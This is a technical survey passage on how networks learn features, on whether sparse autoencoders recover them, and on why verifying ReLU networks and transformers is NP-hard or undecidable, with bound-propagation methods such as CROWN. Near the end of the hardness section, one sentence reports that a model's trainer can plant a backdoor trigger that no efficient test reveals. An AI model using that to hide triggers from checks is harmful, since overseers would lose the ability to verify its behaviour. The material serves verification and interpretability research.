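FACT requires some weight decay. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the weights was poor for most of training, then rose sharply near the end. Every point where training could settle satisfies the equation, including points where the network performs poorly, so the theorem cannot predict which features a particular run will reach.

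### Features that appear in stages

When the weights start very small, the loss often stays nearly flat for long stretches between sudden drops. Kunin and colleagues offer an explanation for networks with one hidden layer. At first every unit is dormant, with weights so small that it adds almost nothing to the output. During a flat stretch, each dormant unit grows slowly and turns towards the direction that correlates best with the network's remaining error. Units grow faster as they get larger, until one is large enough to affect the output noticeably and becomes active. The active units then reduce the loss together, which changes the remaining error and therefore the direction the dormant units turn towards.

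The stages are visible in modular addition. In this version of the task, the network receives two numbers a and b, each encoded as a shifted copy of a fixed list of p values, and has to output the list shifted by a + b. Any such list is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant unit correlates best with the error when it aligns with the strongest wave. Once the network has learned that wave, the wave drops out of the error and the next strongest takes its place. In an experiment with p = 20 and waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, a network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. Its features were cosines, which it used to add numbers as rotations on a circle.

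This account approximates what gradient descent does. Kunin and colleagues prove that for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, the approximation becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they state a conjecture that their simulations support. The general case remains open.

Depth allows another kind of stage, in which each layer builds on the features of the layer below. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified procedure for this. Let z(xi) be the current representation of training input xi, and yi its label, shifted so that the labels average zero. The procedure forms the matrix

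C = (1/n) Σ yi·z(xi)·z(xi)^T

and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, together with the single direction that correlates best with the label. It projects the representation onto these directions, mixes the results with random weights, applies a nonlinear function and hands the outcome to the next layer, which repeats the process. No backpropagation is involved.

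With enough examples of the parity x1·x2, C has a 1 in entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) and zeros elsewhere. Its leading eigenvectors give the features x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 (up to scale), which are the pre-activations of the two-unit example network. The next layer can compute x1·x2 as the difference of their squares divided by four. For x1·x2·x3·x4, every entry of C averages to zero and the procedure finds no features, even though the function is the product of x1·x2 and x3·x4. Depth helps this procedure only when each intermediate step can be detected through simple statistics of the labels, a condition that Dandi and colleagues call low-degree compositionality. Other methods can succeed without this condition, as the recursive feature machines did on parities of four coordinates.

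Where the condition holds, the procedure can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Dandi and colleagues analyse a task with d random inputs and about √d hidden features, each quadratic in the inputs. The label depends on a quadratic combination of those features. They prove that the procedure recovers the hidden features once the number of examples is well above d^2.5, whereas a method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of d^4 even to beat guessing. For d = 100, ignoring constants, these thresholds are 100,000 and 100 million examples.

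They also prove that each layer selects the features that correlate most with the label at a given level of complexity, as measured by the previous layer's kernel. The claim that this procedure approximates the training of real networks is a hypothesis. The derivation assumes that gradient descent trains one layer at a time, that each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one below, and that training has run for only a short time. On a CIFAR-10 task of telling animals from vehicles, the procedure matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, and it found edge detectors like those in ordinary convolutional networks. Gradient descent did better with more data and training time. When Dandi and colleagues trained all layers jointly, as people normally do, the clean layer-by-layer steps disappeared.

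Bhandarkar and Hanin obtain exact formulas by simplifying differently. They study deep linear networks of unlimited width after a single gradient step that updates every layer at once. They compare the dot products between the hidden activations of different inputs, before and after the step. If K is the matrix of these dot products at the start, suitably scaled, and y lists the right outputs, then after a step of size s layer ℓ has

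K + (s²·dℓ/n²)·K·y·y^T·K, with dℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²

The added term makes the hidden-layer representations of inputs with similar correct outputs more alike. Its coefficient dℓ is 1 in the first layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth, so deeper layers change much more. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the order that Dandi and colleagues assume. The two results are compatible only because the networks in each start with different weight scales and train differently. Neither result establishes the order in which the layers of an ordinary network learn.

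Bhandarkar and Hanin then ask whether the new features improve predictions on fresh data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the features give no advantage over a well-tuned kernel method that uses the original ones. They do give an advantage when the inputs vary especially strongly along a direction that also helps predict the output, and noise does not obscure that direction. Both results are theorems about linear networks after one step of training.

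### More features than units

The formulas for W^TW identify directions in a layer's input, and they are indifferent to which unit responds to which direction, because rotating the rows of W into one another leaves W^TW unchanged. Research on language models likewise tends to describe features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, however, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues put forward in 2022, networks store the extra features as overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

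x = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + am·fm

where x is now the list of activations in a layer with n units, the f's are feature directions, and m is much larger than n. The strengths a are never negative, and for any given input most of them are zero.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and f3 = (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's strength can be read by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and applying a ReLU.

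| Features at strength 1 | Activations | Readings for f1, f2, f3 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| f1 and f2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| f1, f2 and f3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active, because the ReLU removes the negative overlap with the other two. Each reading is half what it should be when two are active. With all three, the activations are the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at a time. It also makes single units hard to interpret. The second unit here, for example, is positive for f2, negative for f3, and zero for f1.

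A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the feature directions from a layer's activations. Its encoder computes a long list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU(Wenc·x + benc)

x̂ = Wdec·z + bdec

The columns of Wdec are the learned feature directions, which together form the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

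The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises nonzero entries of z, so that most stay at zero, and its weight λ is unrelated to weight decay. Other versions allow only a fixed number of nonzero entries. Korznikov and colleagues note that early work on small transformers used this method to find interpretable features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that later work scaled it to large commercial models.

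Minimising this loss does not guarantee that the autoencoder finds the directions that generated the activations. Suppose that f1 and f2 are often active together in the example above. The autoencoder can lower the penalty by adding a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), to its dictionary, although only three features generated the data. The new direction rebuilds the sum of f1 and f2 exactly with a total activity of 1, while using f1 and f2 separately requires a total activity of 2.

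### Do sparse autoencoders find a network's features?

Korznikov and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time, using some directions much more often than others. Three of four leading types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, yet recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while the other types recovered almost none. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the right features, and rare features are especially likely to be missing.

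The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so researchers score autoencoders indirectly. In automated interpretability, a language model writes an explanation of what activates a unit, and the score depends on how well that explanation predicts the unit's activity on other text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with randomized weights. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, autoencoders scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word fresh random noise as its input. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparsity of text, in which any one word is usually absent.

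In the random copies, features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found a clearer gap on Pythia-1B. Autoencoders for the trained model did much better than those for the random copy on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability and worse on one test of targeted interventions. So trained models contain learned structure that autoencoders pick up, but a high interpretability score alone is not enough to show this.

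Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on trained models while fixing parts of the autoencoder itself at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single units track known concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on whether changing a few units edits one fact and leaves others alone. If directions that training has barely adjusted do this well, the scores are weak evidence about whether the model uses the fully trained directions.

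Another test is whether repeating the training produces the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 percent of the features were shared. The overlap is larger for smaller dictionaries of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8 percent of features at a dictionary size of 512, but 54.5 percent at 32,768. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary widely.

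*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between independent runs, apart from the order and sign of the features, as a minimum requirement for uses such as oversight. Two results suggest that the disagreement comes partly from the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that when individual features fail to reappear, the subspace they lie in often does, so the runs divide the same subspace along different axes. *Aligned Training* (2026) increases agreement by tying the weights that detect each feature to the direction that reconstructs it. But runs can agree on an incorrect dictionary. In the example with three features, every run might learn the same spurious fourth direction because it lowers the loss.

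### Features and the concepts people use in properties

Training keeps features that lower the loss, whether or not they match human concepts. This makes it hard to prove, for example, that a car's network brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead. Nobody can define that condition in terms of pixels, and the network may not have a feature that could serve as the definition. It may spread the concept of a pedestrian over several directions, or respond to something that accompanies pedestrians in the training images but is an unreliable sign of them elsewhere.

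An autoencoder might have a unit that is active in every pedestrian image someone inspects. A verifier might then prove that the network brakes whenever this unit exceeds 0.5, but that condition is on the autoencoder's output, so the proof would not cover a pedestrian for whom the unit stays at zero. Whether the unit tracks pedestrians remains an empirical question. Features can still serve as intermediate steps in a proof, because each step only needs to be true of the network, whatever a person would call the feature.

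## Why checking a network exactly is hard in the worst case

Checking a ReLU network's activation patterns one at a time can take impractically long. A better method might avoid most of that work, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any method can do so for every network.

### NP-completeness

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with their length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a question of length n is at most about n², n³ or some other fixed power of n. The class P contains the questions that such algorithms can answer. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if finding the certificate is hard.

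A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula such as

(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3)

can be made true. Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and each term is a variable or its negation. The answer is yes if some choice of true and false for the variables gives every clause at least one true term. That choice is the certificate. Checking it takes one pass through the formula, while n variables allow 2^n choices.

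Every question in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time. A question in NP is called NP-complete if every question in NP can be translated into it in this way. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete question would therefore let us answer every question in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

The verification question is whether some allowed input to a network produces an output in a given set. If that set contains the outputs that violate a property, such an input is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first complete verifiers for ReLU networks, includes a proof that this question is NP-complete. The main part of the proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network.

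### From a formula to a network

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

The sum x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 counts the true terms. If no term is true, which happens only at (0, 1, 0), the ReLU receives 1 and the clause has the value 0. If at least one term is true, the ReLU receives zero or less and the clause has the value 1. The network needs one hidden unit per clause, and its first output, y1, is the sum of the clause values.

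But a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is 1/2, the terms of any clause add up to 1.5 and its value is 1, so this input would appear to satisfy every formula. Linear inequalities on the input cannot exclude it, because any set they define that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything in between. The network therefore has a second output, y2, which adds up the following term for each variable x:

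x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x above it. Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends, so y2 is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. Three inputs to the network for the two-clause formula above show how the outputs work together:

| x1, x2, x3 | y1 | y2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | the first clause is false |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | the inputs are not true or false |
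| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | both clauses are true |

The property to check is that no input between 0 and 1 gives both y1 ≥ 2 and y2 ≤ 0. Its counterexamples are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, such as (1, 1, 0). The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula. With k clauses and n variables, it needs k + 2n hidden units, since each variable uses one unit for the ReLU above and another to carry x through the layer. The translation takes polynomial time, so a sound and complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

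Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the original proof, although they did not doubt the theorem. To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues had used the term ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) with a small constant ε. They meant it to lie between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1, but for any ε up to 1/2 it does so for every x from 0 to 1. The input with every variable at 1/2 therefore passes the check, so every formula appears satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead use the term in y2 with its sign reversed. Katz and colleagues made a slightly different repair in a later version.

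The other flaw concerned the certificate. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they had not shown that a short counterexample always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit. Once the pattern is fixed, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample. An expanded version of the paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also supplies the missing bound. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a best solution, it has one with reasonably short fractions, so if there is any counterexample, there is a short one.

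The theorem assumes rational weights, activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces, and conditions that are lists of linear inequalities. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are all zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. One output is enough in the example because y1 is at most 2 and y2 is at least 0 on the allowed inputs, so y1 − y2 reaches 2 only at a satisfying assignment. The problem becomes easy if the network has no ReLUs, because a single linear program then settles it. It also becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows.

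The annual verification competition uses the same construction to test verifiers for bugs. Its SAT ReLU benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden units. The correct verdicts are known in advance, so any verifier that falsely claims a proof on one of these networks can be caught.

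### Why a counterexample is easier to check than a proof

A counterexample for a formula with 100 variables is a list of 100 zeros and ones, which anyone can check by running the network once. A proof that no counterexample exists has to rule out all 2^100 assignments. Sometimes a short argument can do this. For example, if a formula contains all eight clauses that can be formed from x1, x2 and x3 by negating none, some or all of them, every assignment violates one of the eight, whatever values the other 97 variables take.

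Some properties that hold probably have no short proof. Bollig shows that deciding whether a property of this kind holds is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. If every property that holds also had a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm could check, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are the same, though nobody has proved that they differ.

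Rounding makes even counterexamples slightly harder to check. Programs can round differently when they run the same network, so an output very close to the boundary of the property may satisfy it in one program and violate it in another. Earlier editions of the competition allowed small violations of the conditions, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, the input had to meet its condition exactly, and the organisers computed the output in one fixed software environment. If that output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that reported the counterexample kept its points, but the result did not count against a rival that had claimed a proof.

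### Very narrow networks and repeated application

The construction from 3-SAT uses one input per variable. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs has only polynomially many linear regions to check, so hard cases need either many inputs or more depth. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that depth alone is enough. They prove that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with rational weights, a single input between 0 and 1, four units per hidden layer and no limit on depth.

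Their proof packs a whole assignment into one number. Each variable becomes a digit in base 4, 1 for true and 3 for false, so (true, false, true) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. With digits 1 and 3, the valid codes leave a gap between 1/2 and 3/4 in which the output can rise gradually. The function

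4·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 4·ReLU(x − 3/4)

is 0 on every code that starts with 1 and 1 on every code that starts with 3. Later layers extract the remaining digits one by one and evaluate the clauses.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes. To exclude them, Bournez and colleagues build a block two units wide that folds the interval, much as the tent map does. After n repetitions, its output is zero only when the input is very close to one of the 2^n valid codes. Carrying this output through the rest of the network takes one extra unit per layer. If the inputs are limited to valid codes from the start, the problem is NP-complete with only three units per layer. With one unit per layer, it can be solved in polynomial time. The complexity is still unknown for two units per layer in both settings, and for three when every input from 0 to 1 is allowed.

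Verification can be much harder when a network is applied repeatedly to its own output, as in a simplified model of a controller acting step by step. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) considers whether a network with four inputs, four outputs and four units per hidden layer can take some starting point in one region to another region within T steps.

The problem's difficulty depends on how the step limit T is written. If T is written as T tally marks, the problem is NP-complete, because an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the input can simulate every step. If T is written in binary, a limit of a million steps takes only 20 digits, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which certificates can be exponentially long. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, whether or not P = NP. With no step limit,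 the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case.

These results rely on exact arithmetic. The network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, and stores the tape in the digits of two real numbers. A real computer stores only finitely many digits. If the network's state consists of four 32-bit numbers, there are at most 2^128 states, so the sequence of states must eventually repeat, and a program could in principle follow it until it does. The problem is then decidable, but there are still far too many states to search.

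Exact verification may be undecidable for smooth activation functions. Bollig explains that its decidability is equivalent to a famous open problem about real numbers and exponentials when networks use functions such as the sigmoid and properties can freely combine "for every" with "there exists". Bournez and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and either answer is accepted in between. This version is NP-complete for networks six units wide with most common activation functions, including the sigmoid.

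### Transformers

For transformers, the input can also vary in length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders that process a whole text and return a single number, and ask whether some text makes that number exactly 1. This form can express questions such as whether the model ever accepts a text that breaks a formatting rule.

Their undecidability proof concerns an idealised class of encoders. Attention gives all its weight to the positions with the highest score, shared equally if there is a tie. A small ReLU network can process the scores, and each token's representation can include its position number and the sum of all position numbers so far. With texts of any length, this is enough to encode a tiling problem that no program can solve. The results change as the model or the texts become more limited:

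| Limits on the encoder or its input | Is there an accepted text? |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
| number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | undecidable |
| at most n tokens, n written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| at most n tokens, n written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| fixed number of bits, position codes that repeat periodically | decidable, in NEXP |
| fixed number of bits, any position codes | decidable, at least as hard as NEXP |

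The results for a limited number of tokens assume that the encoder runs in polynomial time. The problem is decidable for any such class of encoders, but the completeness results also require the class to include the idealised encoders. The row with periodic position codes also covers ordinary softmax attention.

Deployed language models use a fixed number of bits and have a maximum text length, so undecidability does not apply to them directly. Trying every text is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens.

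### What the theorems imply for trained networks

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete for all ReLU networks. This is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may still be easy to check. The proofs construct hard networks by choosing weights that encode a formula or a Turing machine, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce a loss. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve large formulas from practical applications.

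A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. If a network has a million hidden units but only ten are unstable over the inputs in question, there are at most 1,024 patterns to check. The network built above for a formula with 500 clauses and 100 variables has only 700 hidden units, but 600 of them are unstable.

Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 robustness checks on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, of which about 5 percent were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Networks trained in the ordinary way may be harder to check. Someone could also deliberately make a network hard to inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no efficient test of the model's behaviour will reveal.

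The theorems don't rule out incomplete verifiers, as Sälzer and colleagues point out for transformers. But Bournez and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks four units wide. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time verifier that always gives valid lower bounds on the output must, on some networks, give a bound that falls below the true minimum by more than that constant.

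## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

A verifier can run faster by giving up completeness. It computes a set that is certain to contain every possible output, rather than the exact set of outputs. It starts from the allowed inputs, finds a set that contains every possible output of the first layer, uses that set to find one for the second layer, and continues to the last. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so at each step the verifier replaces the set with a simpler one that contains it. If every point in the final set satisfies the property, the property holds. If some point violates it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point.

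### Intervals and zonotopes

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each unit. The largest value of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The smallest value uses the opposite limits. A ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero. This method, interval bound propagation, needs little more computation than running the network twice.

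In the two-unit example network, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2 when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. Bounding layer by layer therefore puts each hidden activation between 0 and 2, and their sum y between 0 and 4. The true maximum of y is 2. For y to reach 4, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would have to equal 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the input range. The bound includes this impossible case because it treats the two units as independent, although they share the same inputs.

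A zonotope keeps track of such shared inputs. It writes each number as a centre plus multiples of noise terms e1, e2 and so on, which can each take any value from −1 to 1, and different numbers can share a noise term. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, use an example from AI², a verifier from 2018:

x1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2

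x2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3

If a unit computes 2x1 − x2, the centres cancel and the result is 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of x1 (0 to 2) and x2 (1 to 3), so it gives a wider range of −3 to 3.

An affine layer maps one zonotope exactly to another, but a ReLU can introduce error. Suppose a unit's pre-activation z lies between l and u. A stable unit is affine over this interval, so it adds no error. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU's graph bends at zero, and a zonotope has to enclose it between two parallel lines. In the two-unit example, where l = −2 and u = 2, these lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1. The activation is then z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new noise term that covers the strip between the lines.

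With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, this gives

h1 = 1/2 + e1/2 + e2/2 + e3/2

h2 = 1/2 + e1/2 − e2/2 + e4/2

y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2

The second input cancels, and y lies between −1 and 3. Intervals give 0 and 4, so the upper limit here is tighter but the lower limit is looser.

### Linear bounds and CROWN

The two lines don't need to be parallel. The upper line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, 0 at l and u at u. No lower straight line stays above the ReLU over the whole interval. For the lower line, any αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that methods based on zonotopes set α to u/(u − l), which makes the lines parallel, while CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly choose it separately. A common rule picks the slope,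 0 or 1, that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. That slope is 0 if l is further from zero than u, and 1 if u is further.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on y = h1 + h2, it replaces each activation with its upper line, because both have positive coefficients. (An activation with a negative coefficient would get its lower line instead.) It then substitutes the formulas for the pre-activations:

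y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

Over the square, x1 + 2 is at most 3. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the two substitutions for every layer until only the network's inputs remain, then computes the bound from the coefficients. It also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it finds by treating each unit in turn as if it were the output.

The lower bound on y depends on the slopes. If both are 0, then y ≥ 0, which is exact. Slopes of 1/2 give y ≥ x1, so the bound is −1, and slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x1, so the bound is −2. The best slope can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the output is ReLU(z) − z/2 with z between −1 and 1. This equals |z|/2, so it is never negative. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line αz gives (α − 1/2)z, whose minimum is −1/2 when α is 0 or 1, but 0 when α is 1/2.

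The optimised form, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all the units by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early cannot produce a false proof. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, divide the remaining error in such methods into geometric loss, which comes from enclosing a layer's pre-activations in too large a set, and functional loss, which comes from replacing the ReLUs with lines over that set. When the enclosing set for a ReLU layer is a box, the best slopes in α-CROWN give the exact minimum over the box, so there is no functional loss. The geometric loss can still be large because many points in the box may be unreachable.

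In the two-unit example, intervals give an upper bound of 4 on y, and linear bounds give 3. Neither is tight enough to prove that y is at most 2.5, although this is true.

### How error grows with depth

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and no ReLUs, in which every layer multiplies by the matrix

(1/√2)[[1, 1], [1, −1]]

If every layer maps (e1, e2) to ((e1 + e2)/√2, (e1 − e2)/√2), two layers return the original input, but interval bounds still widen by a factor of √2 at each layer. For inputs between −1 and 1, the bounds after one layer are −√2 and √2, which are correct. After two layers they are −2 and 2, although the true values are back between −1 and 1. After 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. A zonotope stays exact because it keeps each value as an expression in e1 and e2, so the second layer's output simplifies to (e1, e2). CROWN also stays exact because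 it multiplies the matrices together before computing bounds.

This growth is called the wrapping effect. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give its rate over k layers as roughly the k-th power of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute weights. Here that eigenvalue is √2.

Zonotopes and linear bounds also accumulate error in ReLU networks. Suppose that another layer of the two-unit example computes ReLU(y − 2). Since y never exceeds 2, this unit is always off. Intervals allow y to reach 4, so they allow the new unit to output up to 2. Linear bounds put y between 0 and 3, so they put the new pre-activation, z = y − 2, between −2 and 1. Because of this error in y, the verifier treats the unit as unstable and relaxes it unnecessarily. The upper line is (z + 2)/3, or y/3, which gives an upper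 bound of 1 on the unit's output.

For units that really are unstable, wider intervals also make the relaxation looser. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). Doubling both l and u doubles this gap, which makes the next layer's intervals wider still.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues wanted to know how much better methods of this kind could become. For one unstable unit, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u is a triangle, given by three inequalities:

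h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

CROWN must use a single lower line for each unit, whereas a linear program can impose both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The program gives the best bound that any method can achieve while relaxing each unit separately over its interval, provided that it includes every unit's triangle and that similar programs have already found the tightest l and u for each unit. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They prove that it also applies to a large family of methods based on Lagrangian duality, which turns the minimisation into a related maximisation.

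Reaching the limit takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving two linear programs for nearly every unit in the network. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes to find out how much this would improve the results. In one experiment, they looked for the largest change that a verifier could prove harmless for ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, this change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change that let an attack succeed. Solving the linear programs exactly closed little of this gap compared with a fast approximate method.

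An attack may miss the smallest harmful change, so part of that gap could come from the attack. A second experiment compared the bounds with an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on adversarial examples, Salman and colleagues bounded the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies after some change of the allowed size:

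| Allowed change per pixel | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.18 to 5.78% | at most 10.04% | at most 13.40% |
| 0.05 | 6.11 to 11.38% | at most 23.29% | at most 33.09% |
| 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |

Even the best linear program gave an upper bound at 0.1 that was nearly twice the exact solver's. The gap was much smaller for networks trained to make such bounds tight. For ordinary networks, though, better algorithms for single-unit relaxations cannot remove most of the error.

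### Relaxing several units together

In the two-unit example, the barrier is 3. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both pre-activations are 1, and each triangle allows an activation of up to 1.5, although the true value is 1. Treating the units jointly removes this slack. The sum |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| always equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2 on the square. A ReLU never outputs more than the absolute value of its pre-activation, so

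h1 + h2 ≤ 2

This inequality involves both activations, and no combination of separate triangles implies it. It gives the exact maximum of y and proves the property.

A verifier can also tighten the relaxation of a single unit by using its individual inputs, not only their weighted sum. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), the inequality h1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds on the square because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2 without any joint inequality. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a single-unit relaxation that is tight enough to pass the barrier. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this relaxation outperforms the strongest possible algorithm that relies on the triangle.

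Joint relaxations require more computation because the number of possible groups of units, and of inequalities within a group, grows quickly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes using a heuristic to select a small subset of units for joint bounds and keeping single-unit bounds for the rest.

There is also a theoretical reason to treat units jointly. A relaxation may be exact for one network and loose for another that computes the same function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions can be computed by at least one network for which a given relaxation is exact. The triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, unlike intervals, can be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function of one input. Joint relaxations extend this to all piecewise-linear functions of one input, convex or not, and need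 only a single layer.

With two inputs, single-unit relaxations fail even for the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the formula

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

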